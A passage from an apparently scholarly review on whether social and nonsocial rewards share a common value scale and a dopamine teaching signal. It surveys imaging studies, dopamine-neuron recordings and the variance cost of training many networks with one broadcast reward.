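All four results were significantly better than guessing. The classifiers did almost as well on the other reward as on their own, unlike the pain and rejection classifiers in the dACC, which failed on each other's comparisons. The two patterns had an average correlation of 0.069 in the left caudate and no significant correlation in the left putamen. Elsewhere in the striatum, the patterns were also weakly similar in the left and right nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

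Wake and Izuma chose the region because money and praise had both raised activity there in the same data. The classifiers could therefore have succeeded by learning that more activity means more reward, without detecting any finer pattern. The correlation between patterns avoids this problem because it does not depend on average activity, but it is small. Its P value of 0.019 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.04.

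The similarity between praise and money is harder to interpret because, in all four regions the study examined, the pattern for strong praise of the participant also resembled the pattern for mild praise of somebody else. Wake and Izuma suggest that both kinds of praise may be rewarding, because people enjoy seeing others do less well. The patterns might instead reflect something else the two conditions share, such as reading words about a person, though that would not explain the match between praise and money.

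Wake and Izuma infer from the small correlations that only a small subset of neurons responds to both rewards. Noisy data would also produce small correlations, so the scans alone can't establish how many neurons respond to both. Recordings from individual neurons are more informative, and the ones they cite are consistent with their inference. In one study of monkeys, only 6% of neurons in the striatum carried information about both juice and pictures of other monkeys. Another found no neurons in the ventral striatum that responded to both juice and cocaine.

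### Judging people and judging odds

*A Common Neural Account for Social and Nonsocial Decisions* (Arabadzhiyska, Garrod and colleagues, 2022) looked for a shared process at the moment of choice. On each trial, 31 participants could keep one point or gamble it for a chance of winning two, so gambling paid off on average only if the chance of winning was above 50%. In the social trials, participants judged that chance from the face of a stranger who they believed had earlier decided whether to share winnings with a partner. In the nonsocial trials, they saw the odds printed over a neutral face.

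The researchers recorded brain waves and fMRI at the same time. In both kinds of trial, a signal over the top of the head rose gradually before the decision, and it rose faster when the choice was easier. Many neuroscientists interpret such a ramp as the brain adding up evidence until it has enough to choose. The ramp's slope was related to activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, which includes the supplementary motor area. Activity there was also linked to activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which responds to value, and the strength of the link varied with how hard the choice was. Arabadzhiyska and colleagues conclude that the brain probably converts both kinds of evidence to a common currency before adding it up.

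The shared region's peak in the nonsocial trials was 28 mm from its peak in the social trials, mostly further forward, although a direct comparison found no significant difference. Some overlap is expected because every decision ended with a button press, which the supplementary motor area helps to prepare.

The study has a more basic limitation as a test of common currency, because the reward was always points. The faces and the printed odds were two sources of information about that reward. The experiment is therefore evidence that people use a common process to judge whether a gamble is worth taking, but not that money and approval share a value scale.

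### Results that complicate the hypothesis

People also care how they compare with others, and a common currency should apply to both wealth and rank. *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains* (Yaple and Yu, 2020) combined 39 imaging studies of money with 23 of social status. It tested the prediction that the brain responds to being better off than someone else as it does to a gain, and to being worse off as it does to a loss.

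Yaple and Yu describe their findings as "partial support" for a common currency. Being better off in money and being higher in status both activated the right striatum, but the shared area was just 22 voxels of 2 mm each. Being worse off in money and being lower in status activated a larger shared area, 804 voxels in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, extending towards the dACC. A region that tracks value on one scale should respond in the same direction for both money and status, but the orbitofrontal cortex responded when people were better off in money and when they were *lower* in status.

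Even the partial support is uncertain. More than half of the money studies used the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, so a response to a low offer may be a response to unfairness. The paper also defines its terms inconsistently. Its introduction uses "upward" for comparisons with someone better off, but its methods section applies the word to cases in which the participant ranked higher. This is probably a wording error, because the money results match those of an earlier meta-analysis. If the error did affect how the status studies were sorted, the orbitofrontal results would agree with the hypothesis and the striatal results would contradict it.

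In *Neural mechanisms underlying reward processing and social cognition* (2025), Ohnishi, Sugawara and colleagues gave 14 people in Japan two tasks. In one, participants won money by pressing a button quickly. In the other, they read short stories and judged whether a statement was true. Some stories were about people's beliefs, such as where a girl thinks her shoes are, and others were about things such as an outdated label in a flower bed.

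Several of the six regions that the researchers associated with social thinking also responded to money, but after correction for the number of regions tested, only the posterior cingulate cortex still showed an effect. It was more active when participants won than when they failed. It also responded more to the stories about people (P = 0.013), but that result would not be significant after correction for six regions. The ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not distinguish between the two kinds of story.

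The study suggests that thinking about people and receiving money rely on mostly different regions, though 14 participants are too few to rule out moderate overlap. This is not evidence against a common currency. A story about misplaced shoes is social but is not a reward, so the hypothesis does not predict that reward regions will respond to it.

### Choosing without a common scale

Walasek and Brown reject the assumption behind all these studies, that there is a universal scale of value. They argue that people compare options only by a particular standard that suits the situation. They give the example of a university committee choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The committee can say who is the better researcher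 and who is the better teacher. But if research and teaching are separate values with no common measure, it cannot say whether a 22-point lead in h-index outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching.

People still have to make such choices, and they can do so by picking the most important standard and ignoring the rest, or by ranking the options on each standard and combining the ranks. Ranking can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose the committee's order is Ana, Ben, Carl for research; Ben, Carl, Ana for teaching; and Carl, Ana, Ben for administration. Ana beats Ben on two of the three standards, Ben beats Carl on two, and Carl beats Ana on two, so the committee's preferences form a cycle. Walasek and Brown connect this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They argue that this helps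 explain why people reverse their preferences in experiments.

Critics of a common scale acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that no such scale exists. They argue that inconsistent choices are less puzzling without one. A defender of value signals can reply that a common scale would also produce inconsistent choices if it were noisy or changed with the context. Yaple and Yu cite evidence that people do judge outcomes relative to the alternatives, so that a small win feels better when others have won less. Extreme cases also challenge the idea that research and teaching can't be traded off. If the better teacher's lead shrank from 3 points to 0.1, most hiring committees would surely choose the better researcher, even if teaching had been their first priority. A rule that ignores small differences could explain this, but it would have to specify which differences count as small.

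The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv raise a different objection, that the brain may not need to store economic values to make choices. An animal could instead learn directly what to do in each situation. If approaching a feeding place turns out well, the animal's chance of approaching it next time might rise from 50% to 60%. That percentage measures how strongly the animal tends to act, not its estimate of what the food is worth. Neurons whose activity rises with value may then be tracking something that usually accompanies value, such as attention or readiness to move.

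This is a serious problem for the imaging studies, because a more valuable reward also tends to attract more attention. The best reply is that people can choose sensibly between options they have never chosen between before. The student's choices involving money predicted the choice between lunch and praise. An animal that had learned only a separate habit for each pair of options would have no basis for choosing between a new pair. People also change their choices as soon as their needs change, whereas a habit normally takes time to unlearn. Someone who has just eaten, for example, may turn down a second lunch. These abilities suggest that the brain keeps some information about how good outcomes are, although a ranking that changes with hunger might be enough to explain them.

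### A scale for choosing and a signal for learning

The common currency hypothesis is about how the brain chooses. The claim that different rewards train the brain through one signal is separate, and either could be true without the other. Researchers can easily confuse the two because they use the word "value" for both.

In an animal with the private wiring, the feeding and companion networks learn from separate signals. For example, the feeding network might value a feeding place at 0.7, and the companion network might value joining the group at 0.4. The animal compares the numbers, goes to the feeding place and receives a reward of 1. The feeding network raises its estimate, but the companion network receives no signal, so its estimate stays at 0.4. The animal therefore chooses on one scale even though each network learns from its own signal. This works only if both networks use the same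 units and the value of food falls when the animal is full.

Different rewards could also share a teaching signal without being compared on one value scale. A dog might learn to sit for biscuits and to come when called for praise, with a single reward signal strengthening both habits. Each habit has its own command, so the dog never has to compare biscuits with praise. Under Hayden and Niv's alternative, an animal stores no values but still needs a signal that determines which actions to strengthen. Different rewards could share that signal even if Hayden and Niv are right about choice.

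*Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates* reports an experiment that measured the signals for choosing and learning separately. Participants learned by trial and error in two matching tasks, one with gains and losses of money and the other with pictures of smiling and angry people. In both tasks, activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of the options at the time of choice, and activity in another part rose with the size of the reward. Activity in the striatum reflected prediction errors, in areas common to both tasks.

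The shared prediction errors are the result most relevant to a common teaching signal, but like the other overlaps, they could be separate signals for money and smiles occurring side by side. The participants also learned about only one kind of reward at a time. A stronger test would be to give people unexpected money while they learn which of two strangers is more likely to smile. If one signal trains both systems, the money should shift their preference towards whichever stranger they had just chosen, even though it reveals nothing about who smiles more. Researchers would also have to check whether the money changed how often participants expected that stranger to smile, because people might simply come to associate the stranger with money.

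## Checking whether the same dopamine neurons serve different rewards

Researchers can record from a single dopamine neuron while an animal eats, drinks or meets another animal. This is better evidence about a shared teaching signal than a brain scan, which cannot show whether the same cells respond to money and to smiles. The recordings mostly suggest partial sharing. Many dopamine neurons respond to more than one kind of reward, but the strength of the response depends on what the animal needs, and some signals reach only one part of the striatum.

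### The classic finding

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error. The main evidence came from monkeys. As *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* describes, the neurons at first fire briefly when a reward arrives. Once the monkey has learned that a stimulus predicts the reward, they fire just after the stimulus instead. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) lists two further signs of a prediction error. The neurons respond less to an expected reward, and their activity drops if that reward fails to come.

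Many researchers took this to mean that dopamine neurons broadcast one number across much of the brain. Lee, Engelhard and colleagues explain why in *A vector reward prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*. Fairly few dopamine neurons supply a large part of the forebrain, and a single neuron can branch through about a cubic millimetre of striatum. The dopamine it releases also spreads beyond the nearest connections. In early recordings, most of the neurons responded to unexpected reward in much the same way.

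Some learning experiments also suggest that different rewards share a single prediction error. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone now accompanies the light. If the same food follows, the animal learns little about the tone, because the light already predicted the food and the error is close to zero. Psychologists call this blocking. Blocking can also occur when a different reward of similar value, such as water, replaces the food. If food and water had separate errors, the water would be unexpected and the tone should gain value.

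Recordings made with only one kind of reward cannot show whether the neurons would respond the same way to another. To find out, researchers have to give the same animal several rewards and check which neurons respond and where they release dopamine.

### Replacing the reward with light

A drink of water affects many parts of a thirsty animal's brain, so it is hard to tell which changes dopamine causes. Campbell and colleagues therefore replaced the water with light. They modified dopamine neurons in mice so that light would activate them, and placed an optic fibre in the nucleus accumbens on one side of the brain. The mice smelled two odours. Light followed one of them on 75% of trials, and nothing followed the other. The researchers matched the stimulation to the effect of a drop of water.

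Over days of training, dopamine activity in the five mice developed the classic signs of reward prediction error. It rose after the odour that predicted the light, fell when the light failed to come, and responded less when the mice expected the light. The effects were small. The response to the odour and the dip after a missing light were each about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Stimulating one small area may be too weak a substitute for water, or natural rewards may supply something else that learning needs.

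Neurons near the fibre came to respond more strongly to the odour, but neurons in the dorsal striatum did not. A dopamine signal can therefore train one part of the striatum and leave another unchanged, even though dopamine neurons branch widely. But the researchers chose where to shine the light, so the experiment does not show that natural rewards produce such local signals.

In untrained mice, they also directly activated striatal neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when the stimulation began and slowed below their normal rate when it ended. The prediction error formula implies this pattern if the striatal neurons represent value, because a rise in value should produce a positive error and a fall a negative one. The circuit made roughly the same calculation in all three parts of the striatum they tested.

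Campbell and colleagues suggest that evolution reused one learning mechanism for several kinds of information. That mechanism could still produce a separate signal for each kind, so the finding is consistent with either separate signals or a single broadcast signal.

The work is still a preprint, and outside researchers have pointed out its limits. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports Kauê Costa's comment that the team measured facial movements but did not test whether the stimulation changed the animals' choices. Nathaniel Daw, one of the researchers behind Lee and colleagues' model, notes that how the brain determines a reward's value is still unclear. The brain would have to make food and company comparable at that step, which the light stimulation bypasses.

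### Food and company

*Overlapping representations of food and social stimuli in VTA dopamine neurons* (Willmore, Minerva and colleagues, 2023) compared natural rewards directly. The researchers tracked activity in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. A motorised slider brought each mouse sweetened milk, a male mouse, a female mouse or an empty box.

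Of 411 neurons, 32% responded to the milk but not the male, 7% to the male but not the milk, and 14% to both. So about two-thirds of the neurons that responded to the male also responded to milk. If the two responses were independent, about 41 neurons would be expected to respond to both, but 59 did. The overlap is well above chance, but many neurons still responded to only one of the two. The strengths of the two responses were also only weakly correlated (0.29).

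Some of that correlation might come from the noise the slider made at every arrival. When the researchers accounted for each neuron's response to the empty box, the correlation fell only to 0.23. General arousal is also an unlikely explanation, because a puff of air that made the mice flinch activated the same neurons as milk or company no more often than expected by chance.

The team then tested the mice once after a free meal of milk and once after 15 to 20 hours without food. The last row of the table shows the overlap expected if the food and social responses were independent.

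| Neurons that responded to | After a meal | Hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 16% | 44% |
| Another mouse only | 9% | 4% |
| Both | 10% | 29% |
| Both, if independent | 5% | 24% |

The published version, *Overlapping representations of food and social stimuli in mouse VTA dopamine neurons* (2023), concludes that stronger motivation for one stimulus increases the overlap. The table suggests a more cautious reading. The overlap tripled but stayed about five percentage points above chance, so most of the growth is what we would expect when so many more neurons respond to food. The change in social responses is more informative, because hunger raised the total share of neurons that responded to another mouse from 19% to 33%, which should not happen if food and company have separate neurons.

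Social experience had a smaller effect. After mice spent two hours with the opposite sex, the share of neurons that responded to both food and the opposite sex rose from 8% to 14%. Most of these neurons had previously responded only to food. The preprint reports no change in the share that responded to both food and the same sex, but the counts it gives, 35 of 321 neurons before and 17 of 306 after, would be a significant fall. Either the counts or the test result must be wrong, so this comparison is a poor check on whether the effect was specific to the opposite sex.

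Switching off inputs to the shared neurons can show whether behaviour depends on them, which recordings cannot. *A ventral hippocampal-lateral septum pathway regulates social novelty preference* describes such an experiment on the lateral septum, a region that connects to dopamine neurons in the VTA. Silencing the septal neurons that project to the VTA disrupted both mice's usual preference for an unfamiliar mouse and their preference for familiar food. Silencing the connection from the hippocampus to the septum affected only the social preference. Social information may therefore travel separately at first and join food information close to the dopamine neurons.

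### Hunger and thirst

If the same neurons respond to several rewards, the brain needs a way to make food matter more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water, then recorded VTA dopamine neurons after a night without either food or water.

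In hungry mice, 72% of the neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice, 62% did. But the average response to the tone for whatever the mouse lacked was about three times as strong as the response to the other tone. The researchers also used a drug to activate *AgRP neurons*, hypothalamic cells that produce hunger, in mice that had eaten freely. The response to the food tone more than doubled, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly.

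*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports a similar result. Activating the same hunger cells increased the dopamine response in the nucleus accumbens to food, but not to a plastic tube. The response to an unfamiliar chocolate pellet was small at first and grew once the mice had experience eating it.

The brain could adjust each reward to the animal's needs and then send it through shared neurons, so these need-specific responses are not evidence for separate food and water neurons. In the toy model of the hungry animal, for example, the food signal *f* fell from 1 to 0.2 as the animal became full, even when both networks received the same broadcast total.

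The two experiments on hunger produced one conflicting result. Hunger increased the number of neurons that responded to company in Willmore and colleagues' mice, but did not change the response to the water tone in Mamaligas and colleagues' mice. One possible reason is that Mamaligas's mice heard a different tone for each reward, so they could tell which was coming, while Willmore's mice heard the same slider before either milk or a visitor. A hungry mouse that heard the slider may have expected milk. An experiment with one tone for food and another for a companion would help settle this.

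Dopamine neurons seem to distinguish food from water more clearly once the food or water is in the stomach. *Reward Bases* describes an earlier study in which researchers put food or water directly into animals' stomachs. Separate groups of dopamine neurons slowly increased their firing, and a neuron's response to food did not predict its response to water. *Reward Bases* adds an analysis of brief responses to cues, in which some neurons followed the prediction error for one kind of reward more closely than for another. So how much the neurons for food and water overlap may depend on whether the animal is hearing a cue or digesting a meal.

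### Water, song and courtship in zebra finches

Even if two rewards activate the same kind of neuron, their signals may go to different places. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) tested this in male zebra finches by measuring dopamine in Area X, a part of the striatum that specialises in song, and in a medial part of the striatum not connected to the song system.

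The researchers made the birds thirsty and taught them that a light meant they could get water by pecking a spout. They also sometimes played a short burst of noise over one syllable of a bird's song, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. When a bird was alone and silent, the water light released dopamine in both Area X and the medial area. During song, dopamine in Area X fell when noise covered the syllable and rose when there was no noise. This error signal appeared in all 19 recordings from Area X but in only two of nine from the medial area.

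This routing could explain why, in the earlier songbird experiment, bursts of noise changed the birds' song but not the places they preferred. If the error signal for song hardly reaches the brain areas involved in learning about places, it can have little effect on that learning.

The signals changed when the researchers introduced a female. The males fetched water less often, and the water light triggered less dopamine release, especially while they were singing to her. The response to a different light, which never signaled water, also fell during singing. The birds had nearly always ignored that light, so the drop was not just because they had stopped drinking. The average error signal for song in Area X fell by about half.

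Meanwhile, dopamine in Area X began to rise sharply when the female called during the male's song. It rose much less in the medial area. Her calls had little effect in either area when he was silent. Knocks, bursts of noise and recordings of female calls did not produce reliable responses, so the birds were not reacting to just any unexpected sound.

Roeser and colleagues conclude that dopamine signals depend on both where they go and what the bird is trying to do. Because the water signal reaches Area X, a drink could in principle reinforce whatever the bird had just sung. But the water light triggered less dopamine release in Area X while the bird was singing, which may make this credit assignment error less likely.

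### Separate errors for separate features

Dopamine neurons can respond differently even when an animal is working for a single reward. In the experiment behind Lee and colleagues' model, mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze with towers on both sides of the corridor and earned a reward by turning towards the side with more towers. Along the corridor, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, and others to the angle of its view or to towers on one side. When the reward arrived, most of the neurons responded similarly.

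Lee and colleagues explain this by breaking the situation into *features*, such as a smell or the sight of a tower. Each feature has a strength x and a weight b, which is how much the feature adds to the expected reward. With N features, the value of a situation is:

V(s) = b₁x₁(s) + b₂x₂(s) + … + b_N x_N(s)

In the model, each dopamine neuron receives mainly one feature and computes an error for it:

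δᵢ = r/N + bᵢ[γxᵢ(s′) − xᵢ(s)]

Every neuron receives an equal share of the reward r, but its second term depends on its own feature. Adding up all N errors turns the N shares back into r, and the weighted features back into the two values:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

The total is therefore the ordinary prediction error. Suppose a mouse can see a companion, which has a weight of 0.3, and then also smells food, which has a weight of 0.5. Both features have a strength of 1 when present, and γ is 0.9. A moment later both features disappear, and the mouse gets either a reward of 1 or nothing.

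| Event | Smell neuron | Companion neuron | Sum | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smell appears | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| The features end with a reward | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The features end without a reward | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The two neurons respond very differently to the smell. At the end, getting the reward instead of nothing raises the error by 0.5 in both. In the maze, too, responses vary on the way to the reward but are similar when it arrives.

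The model also predicts that a neuron that responds to towers should respond more when a tower makes reward more likely. Lee and colleagues went back to their recordings and found that the neurons responded more strongly to a tower on the side that already had more towers than to one on the side with fewer. A later study, *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that fit the model, but notes that they could come from a midbrain visual area instead of the striatum.

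Variety among dopamine neurons therefore doesn't rule out a broadcast of a single error. If dopamine from many neurons mixes before it reaches a cell in the striatum, that cell receives the total error, as in the classic theory. Incomplete mixing gives different cells different errors. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* uses a simulated network to show that even a broad, unspecific projection could in principle deliver an error with several components, though it does not show that the striatum uses one.

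The model provides little evidence about whether food and company share a signal, because r is already a single number that combines all rewards. A neuron that responded to food rewards but never to social ones would not fit the equal shares of r. Dopamine neurons also respond to more than a single number for value can represent. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that rat dopamine neurons fired more when the animal got extra drops of a reward, and also when only the flavour changed. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, judge that the original theory is probably too simple, but argue for extending it rather than giving it up.

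### Cocaine and company

The best evidence for separate dopamine neurons comes from rats that had learned to seek cocaine. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained male rats to poke their noses into a hole for the drug, then stopped supplying it. Weeks later, the rats poked again when the old cues returned. They poked less if they had just spent half an hour with two young rats, but toy rats and anaesthetised rats made no difference.

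Of the 380 dopamine neurons the researchers followed through both experiences, 22% responded only to cocaine seeking, 17% only to company and 9% to both. If the two responses were independent, about 31 neurons would respond to both, and 34 did. This shows no special link between the two responses, but it isn't clear evidence of separate groups either, because dedicated groups should overlap less than chance predicts.

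The team got stronger evidence by permanently labelling neurons active during one experience and using a chemical marker to find those active during the other. Each experience activated about 30% of the dopamine neurons, so by chance about 30% of the neurons active during cocaine seeking would also have been active during company. Only about 9% were. When rats had the same experience twice, the overlap was much higher, so the method could detect neurons that responded both times.

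The two groups also inhibited each other. Activating the social neurons with light produced inhibitory currents in 18 of 25 cocaine-seeking neurons, and activating the cocaine-seeking neurons did the same in 18 of 23 social neurons. In living rats, activating the social neurons reduced cocaine seeking, while activating a random set of dopamine neurons did not. The social neurons also received more input from the dorsal raphe, a source of serotonin, while the cocaine-seeking neurons received more from part of the amygdala.

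The rats received company but only searched for cocaine, so some of the difference may come from getting a reward versus seeking one. To check this, the researchers trained rats to poke for both rewards, and again only 10% of neurons responded to both cues. However, this test used only two rats. Zheng and colleagues also suspect that the mutual inhibition develops during repeated drug use. If so, food and company might not compete in the same way in a rat that has never had cocaine.

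### How dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant events

In the classic theory, a bad outcome is a negative prediction error, and dopamine neurons signal it by firing less. But they fire only a few times a second when nothing is happening, so their firing rate cannot fall very far, and a drop can convey little about whether the outcome was a mild disappointment or a disaster. The theory also gives all dopamine neurons the same role, but some fire more in response to unpleasant events.

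*Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* summarises research that found several types of dopamine neuron in mammals. Some signal good events, some signal bad ones, some respond to anything salient, and some respond to threats. Researchers can often tell these types apart by which part of the striatum they connect to.

Social encounters show a similar division. Cross, Borland and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct subcircuits within the mesolimbic dopamine system encode the salience and valence*, measured dopamine in two parts of the nucleus accumbens while animals had pleasant or unpleasant encounters. In the core, both kinds of encounter caused brief bursts of dopamine, so a burst showed that the encounter mattered but not whether it was pleasant. In the shell, the background dopamine level rose during pleasant encounters and fell during unpleasant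 ones.

These two signals represent different aspects of an encounter. The experiment does not show that social events have their own dopamine neurons, since food and pain might produce the same two signals. Because the signals are separate, a rise in dopamine during rejection would not be evidence that rejection is rewarding unless the researcher knew which part of the accumbens it came from.

*Distinct ventral tegmental area neuronal ensembles are indispensable for reward-driven approach* describes an experiment closely related to the question of social pain. Researchers labelled VTA neurons that were active during social stress in some mice, and those that responded to an opioid drug in others. A chemical marker of activity suggested that other unpleasant events preferentially reactivated the stress neurons, while other rewards preferentially reactivated the opioid neurons. In live recordings,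 the two groups also responded differently to tasty food and electric foot shocks.

This is compatible with a shared signal for social and physical distress, but it is not conclusive. The live recordings combined the light from all the labelled neurons, so they cannot show that any single neuron responded to both social stress and shock. Social stress in mouse experiments also usually includes attacks by another mouse, which cause physical pain. Finally, not all the labelled neurons were dopamine neurons, so the signal they share may not be a dopamine signal.

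### Which wiring the results favour

The toy model had three possible wirings: a broadcast signal, private signals and partial sharing. Most of the results support some sharing, but the point where it occurs differs between them.

| Result | Wiring it favours | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light in one part of the striatum trains that part only (Campbell and colleagues) | Private signals are possible | The researchers chose where the signal went |
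| Food and company activate the same neurons more often than chance predicts (Willmore and colleagues) | Partial sharing | Many neurons respond to only one of them |
| Most neurons respond to both food and water cues (Mamaligas and colleagues) | Broadcast or partial sharing | The recordings don't show where the dopamine goes |
| Water signals reach two areas, but song errors reach mainly one (Roeser and colleagues) | Partial sharing | The study covers only two areas, in male finches |
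| Neurons carry errors for different features (Lee and colleagues) | Broadcast or partial sharing | The answer depends on how far dopamine mixes |
| Cocaine seeking and company activate competing neurons (Zheng and colleagues) | Private | Cocaine may have changed the circuit |
| The accumbens core signals salience and the shell signals valence (Cross and colleagues) | Not a single broadcast | The study compares only social events |

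The finches also show that the toy model is too simple, because it uses one sharing weight for both directions. The water signal reached the song area at nearly full strength, but the song signal hardly reached the medial area. Sharing also weakened when the bird sang. A realistic model would need a separate weight for each combination of reward and destination, and those weights would have to change with what the animal is doing.

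The recordings in finches measured dopamine, but not what the birds learned from it. A direct test would give a thirsty bird water each time it sang a particular syllable at a slightly higher pitch. If the dopamine that water releases in Area X can teach song, the pitch should gradually rise. If the pitch stays the same despite the dopamine release, the systems for song and water reward may share a signal but learn different things from it.

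## Training several networks with one broadcast reward

The dopamine recordings suggest that many networks receive at least part of the same signal. In the toy model, a broadcast signal rewarded the companion network for good food even while the group was ignoring the animal. The network can still learn despite such mistakes, because if it keeps trying different actions, the irrelevant rewards average out and the effect of its own actions remains. But this can take a great many attempts, and it takes more when more networks share the reward.

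### How a network learns from a common reward

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how one number can train a whole network of units that behave partly at random. Each unit produces an output, the environment returns a reward r, and every unit receives that same number. The unit then changes each of its connection weights by

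Δw = α(r − b)e

Here α is the learning rate and b is a *baseline*, a reference level such as the average of recent rewards. The *eligibility*, e, measures how the weight influenced what the unit just did. Williams called rules of this form REINFORCE.

In a common type of unit that either acts (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), each connection's eligibility is (y − p)x, where p is the probability that the unit acts and x is the input through that connection. If p = 0.5 and x = 1, the eligibility is 0.5 when the unit acts and −0.5 when it does not. A reward above the baseline makes the unit more likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward below it makes the unit less likely to.

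Suppose the feeding network controls whether the agent eats a berry and the companion network controls whether it calls to the group. Each outputs yes half the time, independently of the other, and each yes adds 1 to the common reward. The table shows how the feeding network's weight changes, leaving out the learning rate.

| Feeding network | Companion network | Reward | Change with b = 0 | Change with b = 1 |
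|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats | Calls | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eats | Stays silent | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does not eat | Calls | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Does not eat | Stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row, with no baseline, the feeding network's update is in the wrong direction. The network did not eat but received a reward because of the call, so it becomes less likely to eat next time. But the average change is still 0.25 in favour of eating, the same as if the feeding network received only its own reward.

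This works because a weight can affect the reward only through its own unit's output. The average reward is the sum, over the possible outputs, of each output's probability P(y) times the average reward that follows it. Changing the weight changes the probabilities but not the reward that follows a given output. The eligibility is the rate at which the logarithm of P(y) changes with the weight, so:

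dE[r]/dw = Σ E[r | y] × dP(y)/dw = Σ P(y) × E[r | y] × e(y) = E[r × e]

The left side is the *gradient*, the rate at which the average reward rises as the weight increases. The right side is the average of reward times eligibility, which the unit uses to learn. Subtracting a baseline does not change this average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so their changes sum to zero.

No unit needs information about what the others did or how its output affected them. However, Williams's result covers only the average direction of learning in a stable environment. He warns that the rule may settle on behaviour that is better than close alternatives but not the best overall, and that bad luck can lock a unit into an inferior choice. He also describes the rule as "generally very slow even when it succeeds".

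### How the cost grows with the number of networks

If N networks contribute independently and equally to the variation in a total reward, each explains 1/N of the total's variance. The remaining variance is noise in that network's training signal.

We can extend the berry example to N networks that each say yes half the time and add 1 to the shared reward when they do. If the baseline is the average reward, each network's average change is still 0.25, but the variance of the change is (N − 1)/16. Each network therefore needs 4(N − 1) trials for its average change to be twice the standard error, which is a modest level of reliability.

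| Networks sharing the reward | Share of variance each explains | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 10 | 10% | 36 |
| 100 | 1% | 396 |

With more than a few networks, the number of trials needed is roughly proportional to the number of networks, N. All the networks can learn from the same trials, so 396 trials are enough for all hundred. But those trials produce only one reliable step in the right direction, and learning a skill takes many steps.

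Engineers see the same pattern when they train teams of artificial agents. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of one agent's learning signal as approximately

σ²(own exploration) + (N − 1) × σ²(others)

To keep the error constant, the amount of experience behind each update therefore has to grow with N.

The 1/N figure depends on several assumptions:

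- **The contributions vary independently.** If two networks always act together, the total can't reveal which of them earned the reward, however many trials there are.
- **They vary equally.** If one network's contribution has a variance of 9 and another's has a variance of 1, they explain 90% and 10% of the total. An injury or a lost parent could dominate the total in this way and teach quickly, but it would also teach any other network that happened to be active.
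- **They simply add up.** If a berry is worth eating only in company, neither network has a separate contribution.
- **All the networks are still exploring.** A network that says yes 95% of the time adds only about a fifth as much variance as one that says yes half the time. Learning is therefore cheaper if some networks settle before others start.

The amount of noise also depends on what counts as a separate learner. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) compares two ways of learning by random variation. The noise grows with the number of cells if every cell varies its activity, and with the far larger number of connections if every connection varies its strength. Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, avoids this growth by calculating how each connection affects the error.

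Williams showed that REINFORCE and backpropagation can work together. Units that choose at random learn by REINFORCE, and backpropagation passes the correction to the units that feed into them. An artificial agent with ten such networks, each making one random choice, would have ten noisy learners instead of millions. It is still unknown whether the brain has anything equivalent to backpropagation.

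### Eligibility traces and baselines

A reward often arrives after the action that earned it. Williams's version for delayed rewards adds up each weight's eligibility over a whole episode and multiplies the sum by the final reward. This needs just one running total per connection, but it learns especially slowly because it spreads credit evenly over everything the unit did.

An *eligibility trace* that fades gives more credit to recent actions. If the trace shrinks to 80% of its size at each step, an action ten steps before the reward keeps about 11% of its eligibility. Each connection has to hold its trace until the reward arrives. Fading helps only if recent actions are the likely causes of the outcome, so it would work badly for a berry that makes the animal ill the next day. A trace also cannot separate two networks that acted at the same moment, since both have fresh traces when the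 reward comes.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes some of the noise that other networks add. In the berry example, raising the baseline from 0 to the average reward of 1 cuts the variance of the feeding network's changes by 80%, from 0.3125 to 0.0625. A simple average requires storing only one number. The baseline must not depend on the network's own current choice, because subtracting it could then remove part of that choice's effect on the reward.

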